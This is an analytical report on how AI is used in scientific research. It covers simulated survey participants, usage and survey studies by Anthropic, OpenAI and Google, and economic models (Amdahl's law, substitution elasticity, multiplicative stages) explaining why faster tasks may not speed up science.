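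Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes measuring something that exists now from forecasting something that has not happened yet. Recht is baffled by silicon sampling but sees nothing wrong with forecasting an election without talking to voters, because the count will show who was right. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data missed the margin in 14 races by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages, so it was less accurate but not useless. No later count would reveal an error in a simulated survey of what people think about a new tax.

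Defenders of simulated participants can cite cases in which simulated averages came close to human ones. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs in which simulated shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys, measured against 9,300 people's ratings of personal-care products. However, those ratings recorded stated intentions rather than purchases. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* quotes the researcher Anthis, who argues that social science needs simulations to keep up with a fast-changing society and that another year of work could improve them substantially.

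A more cautious proposal is to keep real participants and add a model's predictions to their data. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) calls silicon sampling unreliable as a substitute for participants, but shows when adding predictions makes an experiment more precise. The method uses the same correction that fixes a model's labels. The reduction in sample size depends on R², the square of the correlation between the predictions and participants' actual responses. At the twins' average correlation of 0.20, R² is 0.04, so a survey that needed 1,000 people would still need about 960. It would need about 690 for the outcome that Peng and colleagues single out, where the correlation is 0.56. A researcher can find out which case applies by surveying a few dozen people first.

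Some organisations will not replace human participants with simulated ones. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that only real people answer Pew's surveys.

### Piloting a study

A pilot is a small trial run that helps researchers design the main study. Errors matter less in a pilot because real participants come next. Suppose a health department has 40 versions of a vaccination reminder and enough money to test five. A model can rank all 40 in minutes, and if the ranking is bad, the only consequence is that the department doesn't test the five best versions. Nobody would have piloted 40 versions with people, so the ranking is an added task. Even GPT-4 ranked effects well, and Bickley notes that averaging its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

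Using twins to estimate the size of an effect is riskier, because the team uses that estimate to decide how many people to recruit. The team can compare the forecast with earlier experiments and plan for a smaller effect than forecast. It still needs a few human volunteers to check whether the questions make sense, because a twin that already has information about how surcharges work will not reveal that a question about them is badly worded.

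The ability to rank messages can be misused. The *Nature* study also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated. A model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose among existing ones.

### People who cannot be asked

Researchers cannot get some kinds of data from human participants. A historian cannot interview 14th-century villagers, and an ethics committee would not let a psychologist put volunteers in real danger to see how they react. Someone who took a training course cannot report what would have happened without it, although Vivalt mentions work by Chetty and colleagues that uses digital twins to predict this.

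A model adds something in these cases because there was no human data to replace. But without that data, nobody can draw a random sample to correct the model, so how far to trust its answers depends on whether similar people can provide a test. If a lottery decided who got a place on the training course, the people who lost show whether the predictions are right on average. There is no such group for the villagers. Most of them left no writing, so a model would be imitating the few who could write, or modern authors' ideas about the rest. Its answers might suggest what to look for in court records or wills, but they are not evidence of what villagers thought.

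Groups that are merely expensive to reach, such as migrants or people in remote areas, do not belong in this category, because researchers can still question them. Bickley also warns that simulations are likely to be weakest for communities poorly represented in the training data.

### Verdicts

Labelling is ready for automation when trained people agree on the answers, which researchers can check by having them label the same random sample by hand. Simulated participants are useful for choosing what to test on real people, but they cannot replace a survey. Their errors are large on new topics and for some groups, and researchers cannot detect those errors without asking real people.

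| Part of the task | Verdict, December 2026 | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the codebook | Augment | Define the concept and settle unclear cases |
| Labelling a few thousand items with clear rules | Automate | Label a random sample and correct the estimate |
| Labelling a disputed concept | Augment | Review texts on which models disagree and report a range |
| Inventing categories for complex texts | Augment | Read the texts and revise the model's categories |
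| Labelling millions of items | Add | Label a random sample and correct the estimate |
| Measuring what people think or do | By hand | Answer the questions |
| Making a human sample more precise | Augment | Take part, in slightly smaller numbers |
| Ranking many versions before a study | Add | Test the best ones on real participants |
| Estimating the size of an effect in advance | Augment | Compare the forecast with earlier experiments |
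| Simulating people who cannot be asked | Add | Treat the answers as hypotheses and look for a test |

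## What usage records and surveys show

Tests of single tasks show what a model can do, but not which tasks scientists give it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a study that combined records of how scientists use the company's AI with a survey of scientists.

### Whose records they are

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, with 128,914 in Claude's general tools and 78,135 in Claude Code. All came from consumer plans, which excludes scientists who work through an institution's account. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), one language model judged whether a session was scientific research, and a second assigned it to one of 7,262 research tasks. Anthropic kept only these labels, to protect unpublished work. It also surveyed 528 scientists, mainly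 active AI users in the life and health sciences, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. They compared seven fields, including biology, engineering and mathematics, but no social sciences. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) gives a total of 580,186 scientific messages between 20 August and 22 September, about nine per academic per day. Software sorted the messages by activity, and 251 of the academics answered a survey.

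The third study, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), is a collaboration between Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It starts from about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The researchers used software to remove personal and educational interactions, keep those linked to occupations in which research is common, and then pick out the scientific work. They also collected citation data on more than 2,600 specialised models, such as AlphaFold, and surveyed more than 600 scientists.

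All three companies were studying their own customers. Liao is a paid contractor at OpenAI, and both co-authors are affiliated with the company. Outsiders can rarely repeat such work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold the data and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. In a 2026 Anthropic pilot, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each, but Anthropic still collected the data.

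The classifying software also makes errors. Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 invented transcripts with known labels, and it got the field right in 83% of them and the exact task in 69%. Half of the transcripts contained the wording of the label, which made them easier to classify. On the other half, the classifier got 64% of the tasks right. Broad categories should be more reliable, since a wrong task can still fall in the right category, but even a low error rate can distort small ones. The classifier put 4.2% of Claude sessions under idea generation. If it wrongly placed 2% of all other sessions there, nearly half of that 4.2% would be mistakes.

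### Analysis at one company, reading at another

Data analysis is the largest category of research use on Claude, while reading and writing together account for more than half of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) quotes shares for Gemini, where analysis is also the largest category. It also quotes an earlier set of OpenAI figures from June and July. The table lists the main numbers by stage of research. The time column gives Anthropic's estimates, and a dash does not mean zero.

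| Stage | Share of research time | Claude | Claude Code | ChatGPT and Codex | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | – | – | – | 27.7% | – |
| Question | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7% (ChatGPT only, June–July) | – |
| Data collection | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| Analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% | – | 42% |
| Writing | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% | 26.9% | 14% |

Some of the disagreement comes from who uses each product and for what. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the research sessions on Claude Code. If a physicist drafts papers in ChatGPT and runs simulations with Claude Code, OpenAI's records would show only the writing and Anthropic's only the simulations.

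The categories also differ. OpenAI counts writing code and analysing data as separate activities, whereas Google has a single category for data analysis and modelling, so the two could classify a request for a regression script differently. OpenAI's ranking has also changed during the year. In January, the company reported that writing and communication was the most common use among scientists and engineers, and analysis and calculation the least common, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026). By June and July, reading had overtaken writing, accounting for more than 35% of ChatGPT requests compared with more than 30% for writing, according to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*.

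The companies also differ in whether they count sessions or messages, which changes the shares. Suppose a biologist sends Claude Code two messages to have a dataset analysed, then asks eight questions about a paper in a second session. Analysis makes up half of the sessions but only a fifth of the messages. OpenAI also calculates the shares for each scientist before averaging them, so someone who sends 1,000 messages counts no more than someone who sends 50, whereas a plain count of sessions gives heavy users more weight.

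Surveys measure the share of people who have ever used AI for a task. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 97% of those who regularly used coding agents and 77% of other AI users had used AI to write code, but only a third of all AI users had used it to draft prose. Yet drafting manuscripts was the most common task in the Claude records, at 18.6% of sessions. The difference could arise because a minority of users draft with AI very often, because the two studies covered different fields, or because they were six months apart.

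Because of these many differences, the rankings reflect each product and its users more than science as a whole. However, generating ideas consistently makes up only 2% to 8% of use in the available figures.

### Use compared with time and capability

A task's share of sessions is more informative when compared with its share of researchers' time. Writing's share of Claude sessions is twice its share of research time. Data gathering's share of sessions is only two-fifths of its share of research time, largely because so much of the work is physical. Claude use can be higher when data is collected online.

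The time estimates come from SciNet, a dataset of research tasks built with a language model and checked against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols. The shares are of research time only. Teaching, refereeing and other work that SciNet does not count as research take up 63.4% of researchers' time. Data analysis takes 27.6% of research time but about 10% of all working time, so a tool that made it instantaneous would free about half a day a week.

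Anthropic also compared use with what AI can do. A language model compared research tasks in pairs and judged which one AI could handle better, and the company turned these judgments into Elo-style ratings. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, had about twice their expected share of sessions on Claude and four times on Claude Code. Scientists hardly used either product for tasks in the bottom fifth, such as purifying mixtures in a laboratory.

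The ratings were highest for tasks that suit reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many answers and learns from a score. A task suits this method if someone can verify the result or simulate the work and get quick feedback. Xinzhiyuan's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.78, compared with 0.69 for purely mental work and −0.57 for hands-on work. This supports the idea that a clear measure of success matters more than the stage of research. But language models rated the tasks and also built the dataset that describes them, so part of the correlation may reflect agreement between models' outputs. Exposure scores have the same problem. The usage figures are better evidence because they record people's choices.

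### Who supplies the idea

The scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked generating ideas first in importance for their results and gathering data second, yet both tasks are among those with the least Claude use for the time they take. Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves or find AI weak at it. The usage records may also miss some idea generation, because the classifier gives each session only one label. If an economist spends an hour on regressions with Claude and then asks what could explain an odd coefficient, the classifier will probably label the session as data analysis.

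In Claude Science, the company's tool for researchers, idea generation made up 8% of sessions, close to its 7.1% share of research time. It is unclear whether the tool encourages this use or attracts people who already wanted it.

OpenAI's study looks inside the requests. OpenAI reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The bar was low, since three such messages were enough and the average participant sent more than 300 scientific messages in all. Sun Xiaowen (2026), in *科学家拿AI干什么？*, gives the breakdown of these messages:

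| What the scientist asked for | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Help with a question the scientist supplied | 35% |
| Improvements to an idea the scientist already had | 36% |
| A proposal for what to study | 23% |
| Unclassified | 6% |

In about 71% of the messages, the scientist brought the question or the idea, which looks like augmentation. Who supplies the idea depends on how far the project has got. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often asked the model what to investigate, whereas those working on a specific question usually supplied it and asked for criticism or refinements. This division of labour makes sense if models are good at producing long lists but poor at choosing from them.

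The messages do not show what scientists did with the proposals. A scientist who asks for 20 topics may reject them all or spend years working on the first one. Liao told *Nature* that an important open question is how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers, as Xu Yue (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*.

### Delegation, follow-ups and the three labels

OpenAI measured how often scientists stayed involved after the model answered. It counted a follow-up when a scientist used their next message about a scientific task in the same conversation, sent within seven days, to ask for clarification, checking or revision. The average scientist followed up on 31.8% of requests. Within the same kind of task, follow-ups were more common when the request required more scientific expertise.

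Following up suggests augmentation, because the user has read the answer and wants it improved. But the other 68% of requests are not all automated, because a chemist who checks a reaction against a textbook, or who finds the answer useless and closes the window, sends no follow-up in ChatGPT. The measure can also overstate scrutiny, since a request to shorten an abstract may count as a revision even if nobody has checked its claims.

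The evidence on delegation, by contrast, suggests automation, though of smaller pieces of work more than whole projects. Requests for a whole research project from start to finish made up 0.4% of messages in OpenAI's study. Claude did the work on its own in more than 70% of Claude Science sessions, compared with 23.7% on ordinary Claude, and an average Claude Science session produced work that would take a person 10.3 hours.

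Delegation is growing outside science too. The share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in 2025, according to Anthropic figures quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI just released its biggest study on ChatGPT's users*. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who had handed over at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

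These figures show who does the work, but whether a task counts as automated or augmented depends on who is responsible for the result. If a biologist has Claude Science test how 50 molecules might bind to a protein and then examines each result, the task is augmented, however long the model worked alone. If the biologist examines only three before publishing the list, the task is automated. The usage record would be the same in both cases, so researchers would also need to know what people did with the output, for example by interviewing a sample of users soon after the session.

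Added work is harder still to find. A record may show that a historian had a model label 50,000 letters, but not whether the historian would otherwise have hired assistants, labelled 500 letters by hand or chosen another topic. Finding that out requires a record of what the person did before, or a comparison group without the tool. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists said they put most of the time AI saved them back into research. AI therefore probably led to some extra work, though it may have been more of the same tasks rather than new ones.

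Much of the AI used in science also doesn't appear in chatbot records. The scientists in that survey used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Scientists use specialised models to make predictions and to generate and classify data, and general language models for coding, writing and everyday analysis. A laboratory could automate most of its image classification without using a chatbot such as Gemini.

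### Hours saved and hours spent checking

Scientists in the Google survey estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. OpenAI's respondents said that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI, on average across eight kinds of work. The ratio was nearly three for coding and about two for generating ideas.

The two estimates are easier to compare in hours. If a scientist spends eight hours a week on work that AI speeds up, and that work would otherwise take 1.9 times as long, or about 15 hours, AI saves seven hours. If the scientist works 45 hours a week and spends the rest teaching, running experiments and sitting in meetings, the same work would take 52 hours without AI. That is about 16% more, so the OpenAI figure does not imply that a scientist's whole output has nearly doubled.

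Some of the saved time goes into checking. About 45% of OpenAI's respondents said the time they spend checking or correcting answers limits the value of AI. Scientists in the Google survey also reported that verification takes substantial time and that they have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Researchers have always checked their own work, but reading code or prose that nobody in the laboratory wrote is a new task. This checking can take up most of the time people still spend on a task, as it did in data extraction.

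People can easily forget the time spent checking a model's output when they estimate how much time it saved. Suppose a model takes five minutes to write a program that would take a scientist three hours, and the scientist then spends an hour and a half testing it. The true saving is 85 minutes, but a scientist who forgets the testing will report a saving of nearly three hours.

Respondents may also have reasons to rate AI generously. Those in OpenAI's survey had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then volunteered to answer questions about AI. Alex Glynn, the critic of disclosure exemptions, told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

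### Estimated and measured speed-ups

Experimental evidence supports Glynn's doubt. In the randomised comparison of teams checking published papers, participants with ChatGPT said it had sped up their work, but on average their teams finished no sooner than teams without it.

The clearest test of whether people can judge how much time AI saves them involved programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools are now far better, so the slowdown is out of date. But the developers were wrong about whether AI had saved them time even when they had just finished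 the work, and better tools may not correct that mistake.

An experiment can avoid the problem by counting output instead of asking about time. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports such a trial, which began in March with researchers who did not yet use coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

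| Share using AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

Because the trial had a control group, the 14% is direct evidence of added work. On average, the researchers would not have started those extra projects in that time without the offer. The row for robustness checks is less informative, since people in the control group may have run just as many by hand. The gaps in the table are modest. Many people who were offered free access did not use AI for these tasks, and many in the control group did, so the trial measures the effect of free access and probably understates the effect of regular use.

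This result looks quite different from that of the same research programme's non-randomised survey at the start of the year, in which researchers who already used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Early adopters may have been more productive anyway, which could explain much of that lead, although they had also had longer to learn the tools. In the same survey, 88% of respondents rated AI above 5 out of 10 for making social scientists productive at writing publishable papers. The trial has not supported their view so far, but a social science paper often takes more than six months, and some of the additional projects may still become papers.

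## Why a faster task may not mean faster science

The extra projects that social scientists started with Claude Code have not yet led to more papers. Slow publication may be the only reason, but a bottleneck at a later stage, such as revising or refereeing, would probably have the same effect. Suppose a department starts and finishes 50 projects a year. If AI lets it start 57 but the later stages can still handle only 50, seven more projects join the queue each year and output stays the same. Liao and colleagues caution that speeding up some tasks with AI may do little for scientific progress while other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

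### When every stage is needed

Consider a project that takes ten months, with six months of reading, analysis and writing and four months of experiments. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the six months shrink to 0.6 and the project takes 4.6 months. In general, if a share s of a project's time becomes k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.6 and k = 10, the project runs 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time, the experiments would still take four of the original ten months, so the project could run at most 10/4, or 2.5, times as fast. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer.

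Once a task is ten times faster, speeding it up further hardly shortens the project, so it is better to extend AI to other tasks. If AI also sped up one of the four months of experiments tenfold, s would rise to 0.7 and the gain to 2.7 times, more than infinitely fast desk work alone would achieve.

The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that automating all cognitive labour, about a third of the American economy, would raise output by only 50%, even if the machines were infinitely productive. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". A desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen in proportion.

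### How far cheap tasks can replace expensive ones

Amdahl's law sets too strict a limit on how much most research can speed up, because it assumes that a project always needs the same amount of each task. A team whose simulations come to take almost no time will probably run more of them and do fewer experiments.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage change in the ratio of two tasks when their relative cost changes by 1%. Suppose a team runs one simulation per experiment, and simulations become 100 times cheaper. If the elasticity is 0, the team still runs one simulation per experiment. If it is 0.5, the team runs 10 (100^0.5), and if it is 1, the team runs 100.

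In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones builds this flexibility into a model of research. A team has a fixed budget and chooses the mix of tasks that gives the fastest progress. It hands a task to a machine only if the machine does it more cheaply than a person. "Machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The speed of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

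The parameter θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks by determining how the model averages the tasks' outputs. When θ = 1, the model uses an ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. When θ = −1, it uses the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. For example, if two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one improves without limit, their harmonic mean stays below 2. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − θ), so it is 0.5 when θ = −1.

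At that elasticity, if tasks that take a share s of the budget become k times cheaper, progress speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/√k)²

With s = 0.6 and k = 10, the gain is 2.9 times, and the limit rises from 2.5 to 6.25. The gain is larger than under Amdahl's law because the team can do more of the faster tasks to make up for doing fewer of the slower ones.

In Jones's own examples, θ is −1, machines start with a third of research spending, and people do half of the tasks.

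| What changes | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at all the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
| AI does half of those machine tasks, and only AI becomes infinitely productive | 1.44 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over a quarter of people's tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of people's tasks | 225 times |

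The number of tasks that machines can do therefore matters more than how well they do them. For a tenfold acceleration, machines have to take over at least roughly half of people's tasks, however productive they are. At 60%, they must also become about 100 times as productive, and at 80%, about ten times.

All these numbers depend heavily on θ, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Jones uses −1 because an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which Jones co-wrote, found roughly that value in the median field. But that study measured how the contributions of different people combine in a team, and tasks may combine differently. Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but we can't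 infer from it whether θ is −1 or −0.5. To estimate θ, Jones suggests experiments that vary how well each task is done and measure the effect on the final result.

The multiples also describe only the initial acceleration. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, the long-run gain will be smaller.

### Multiplying the stages

Agrawal and colleagues combine the stages of research by multiplying them. In their formula, the expected number of discoveries per scientist in a given period is

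α × βA × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that the team comes up with a question, and βA is the chance that it finds an idea for answering that question, which rises with A, the stock of existing knowledge. The other two terms are γ, the share of designs that pass a test, and δ, the number of tests a scientist can run. Dividing the product of the four terms by A gives the model's measure of scientific productivity, αβγδ.

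Suppose a team looking for a drug comes up with a question in half of all months and finds an idea for 20% of its questions. One in a hundred of the molecules it designs binds to the target, and each scientist tests 50 molecules a month. That makes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 50, or 0.05 discoveries per scientist per month. If a better model raises the share of molecules that bind from one in a hundred to one in ten, the output of the whole process also rises tenfold, to 0.5. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold improvement in one stage could do this only if that stage took up all the time.

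The formulas give different answers partly because they measure different kinds of improvement. In Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain in design means the team finishes its designs in a tenth of the time. In the product, it means ten times as many designs work, so the team needs a tenth as many tests to find one that does. Agrawal and colleagues also count only the time scientists spend on testing, and assume the team has enough people to run every test it needs. Better designs therefore reduce the only work that takes time in their model. A tool that produced the same designs faster would not change γ.

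Any stage can still be a bottleneck when the stages are multiplied together, because a value close to zero at one stage keeps the result close to zero. Some gains also have a ceiling. If 20% of designs already work, better designs can raise output at most fivefold. The formula also counts a passed test as a discovery, so it leaves out whatever comes afterwards. A company with ten times as many promising molecules may not be able to afford ten times as many clinical trials.

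Other models multiply the inputs but give each a weight. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI research as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power fixed, ten times as much labour gives 3.5 times as much progress. Progress has no upper limit as labour increases, but it grows less than proportionally.

The table compares the approaches. The first three rows show what happens when tasks that take 60% of the budget become ten times cheaper.

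| How the tasks combine | Gain | Limit as the tasks become free |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (Amdahl's law) | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Elasticity of 0.5 (Jones) | 2.9 times | 6.25 times |
| Weighted product (elasticity of 1) | 4 times | None |
| Unweighted product, with one stage ten times as productive (Agrawal and colleagues) | 10 times | None, but success rates stop at 100% |

### Anthropic's scenarios

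Anthropic's report on how scientists use Claude uses an economic model to estimate how much AI could raise research output. Benjamin Jones is one of the lead authors, so the report's figures do not independently test his approach. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the main results.

| Field | Current AI, widely adopted | All non-physical stages automated |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
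| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

The range for chemistry also covers biology and materials science, where scientists spend about 40% of their research time on physical work. According to Xinzhiyuan's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), Anthropic's report estimates that current AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the researcher hours in a new project, with a median of 38%. If that 38% took no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.6 times.

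The report's authors present the results as scenarios and not as forecasts, as *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* notes. They rest on several assumptions:

- **Scientists adopt AI widely.** Among the quantitative social scientists whom Anthropic surveyed for its trial, regular use of coding agents doubled between March and October 2026, but only to 40%.
- **The research budget stays the same.** Money that AI saves on one task pays for more research.
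- **Equipment and materials add little to the cost.** The model does not fully account for them, although a laboratory that runs three times as many reactions needs more chemicals and more time on its instruments.
- **The extra research is as good as the old.** The model does not fully account for the quality of hypotheses either.

Jones's formula gives similar results for the second scenario if AI makes all non-physical work 16 times cheaper and the elasticity is 0.5. A field with no physical work then sees a 16-fold gain, and one that spends 40% of its budget on physical work sees a 3.3-fold gain. If physical and non-physical work had to be used in fixed proportions, the second field's gain would be only 2.3-fold. This suggests that a three- to fourfold gain in the laboratory sciences requires scientists to replace some of their experiments with desk work, though it does not show how Anthropic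 arrived at its figures.

The second scenario may also be a long way off. In Anthropic's survey of scientists, most of whom already use AI, about 40% expect models to carry out whole research projects independently by 2030, 64% expect it by 2035, and 16% think it will never happen.

### What AI cannot hurry

Some delays don't depend on how fast researchers work. If a funding agency makes its decisions once a year, a scientist who writes a proposal in a week instead of two months may still wait until the same date for an answer. When everyone writes faster, the agency receives more proposals. If it can fund only 200 projects and applications rise from 1,000 to 2,000, the success rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the extra proposals produce no extra research.

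Clinical trials have to wait for patients to enrol and for outcomes to appear. If a trial needs 300 people with a rare disease and the participating hospitals can recruit ten a month, recruitment takes two and a half years. A study of whether a treatment improves five-year survival takes at least five years, even if a model analyses the data in an afternoon. Agrawal and colleagues expect clinical testing and regulation to limit progress in medicine for these reasons. Automated laboratories do not shorten these waits much because they mostly handle liquids and cells. Many scientists already report that their main delays have moved to experiments and other late stages.

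A discovery may also go unused for years. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation, however many AI researchers produce them. Jones calls this kind of problem a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Similarly, someone whose cancer is cured can still die of heart disease, so a large gain in lifespan requires progress against many diseases at once.

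These delays make the boldest predictions hard to defend without further assumptions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, a tenfold acceleration. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, this is possible only if the work that AI cannot speed up takes at most 10% of the time. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5, that work can take up to 32% of the budget. Physical work alone takes about 40% of research time in the laboratory sciences, so Amodei's prediction also requires AI to reduce the amount of physical work, or funders to pay for much more of it.

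### Ways around a bottleneck

One way to make science as a whole faster is to reorganise research around the stages that AI has sped up. Agrawal and colleagues cite the economists Mullainathan and Rambachan, who compare this to the arrival of electricity in factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their factories' layout.

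A laboratory could make a similar change by using one set of experiments to answer several questions. In the ten-month project, the experiments took four months and AI cut the desk work to 0.6 months. If three studies share the same experiments, they take 4 + 3 × 0.6, or 5.8 months in total. That is less than two months per study, about five times faster than the original ten. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2.5 times when each study needs its own experiments, but sharing them reduces the experimental time per study. However, testing many questions on one dataset produces more false positives unless the team corrects for them.

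In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman expects such changes to take a long time. Computers spread through offices in the 1980s, but the productivity gains arrived only in the late 1990s, after organisations had changed how they worked. Blekhman cites a recent study of business executives in which about 90% of firms said that AI had made no measurable difference to their productivity over three years. Universities change slowly, so a long delay seems likely, though AI is improving much faster than office computers did.

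Simulation can replace some experiments. If it replaced half of those in the ten-month project and took almost no time, the project would shrink to 2.6 months. This works only if the simulation is reliable, which scientists have to establish with real experiments. The disputed materials for capturing carbon dioxide, which came from 40 million simulations, show why this check is needed. Simulation is therefore most useful for rejecting bad candidates early, when a mistake means missing a good candidate rather than reporting a false result.

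The best-supported reply is that better ideas need fewer tests. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the expected number of tests before a success is one divided by the success rate, so raising the rate from 1% to 10% cuts the number from 100 to ten. RFdiffusion improved the success rate by even more for designing proteins that bind to a target. Researchers at McMaster University and MIT used AI to screen many chemical compounds and found abaucin, a possible antibiotic against the dangerous bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*. They still had to test abaucin, but the screening reduced the number of other compounds they had to test.

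Fewer failures mean more results, but they do not make any single test faster. Suppose that one in ten drugs succeeds in clinical trials and that AI raises this to one in five. The same spending on trials then yields twice as many successful drugs. But each trial takes as long as before, so a patient waiting for one particular drug gets it no sooner. The pace of biology limits how soon a given result can arrive, while money, staff and success rates limit how many results arrive each year. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks comes from confusing the two. AI is likely to increase the number of results per year well before it shortens the wait for any one of them.

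### The rising value of the tasks that remain

When AI speeds up one task, speeding up the others becomes more valuable. Suppose the laboratory with the ten-month project can buy a machine that halves its experiment time. Before AI, the machine would cut the project from ten months to eight, so the laboratory could complete 25% more projects a year. After AI has cut the desk work to 0.6 months, the same machine shortens the project from 4.6 months to 2.6, so the laboratory can complete 77% more. The laboratory should now be willing to pay much more for the machine, or for a technician who saves as much time.

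AI companies face a similar choice. Their researchers need computing power to test ideas, so when AI makes them more productive, buying more computing power becomes more worthwhile. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's AI research. Tadepalli argues that the company also had a strong incentive to expand its computing power during that time, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to less than half.

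The same effect applies to people. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that the labour market tends to value a task less once a new technology performs it. In Jones's model, spending moves to the tasks that people still do. If machines do half of the tasks and cost the same as people for the same output, people receive half of the budget. If the machines become 100 times cheaper, people receive 91% of the budget for the same half of the tasks.

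This lasts only as long as people keep those tasks. If the machines took over 90% of all tasks at the same cost advantage, people's share of the budget would fall to 53%. That is still a large share for a tenth of the tasks, but whether it goes to higher pay or more hiring depends on how many people can do the work. Laboratories will compete for technicians and pay them more if only a few can perform a delicate operation on a mouse, but will hire more graduates if any new graduate can learn it in a week.
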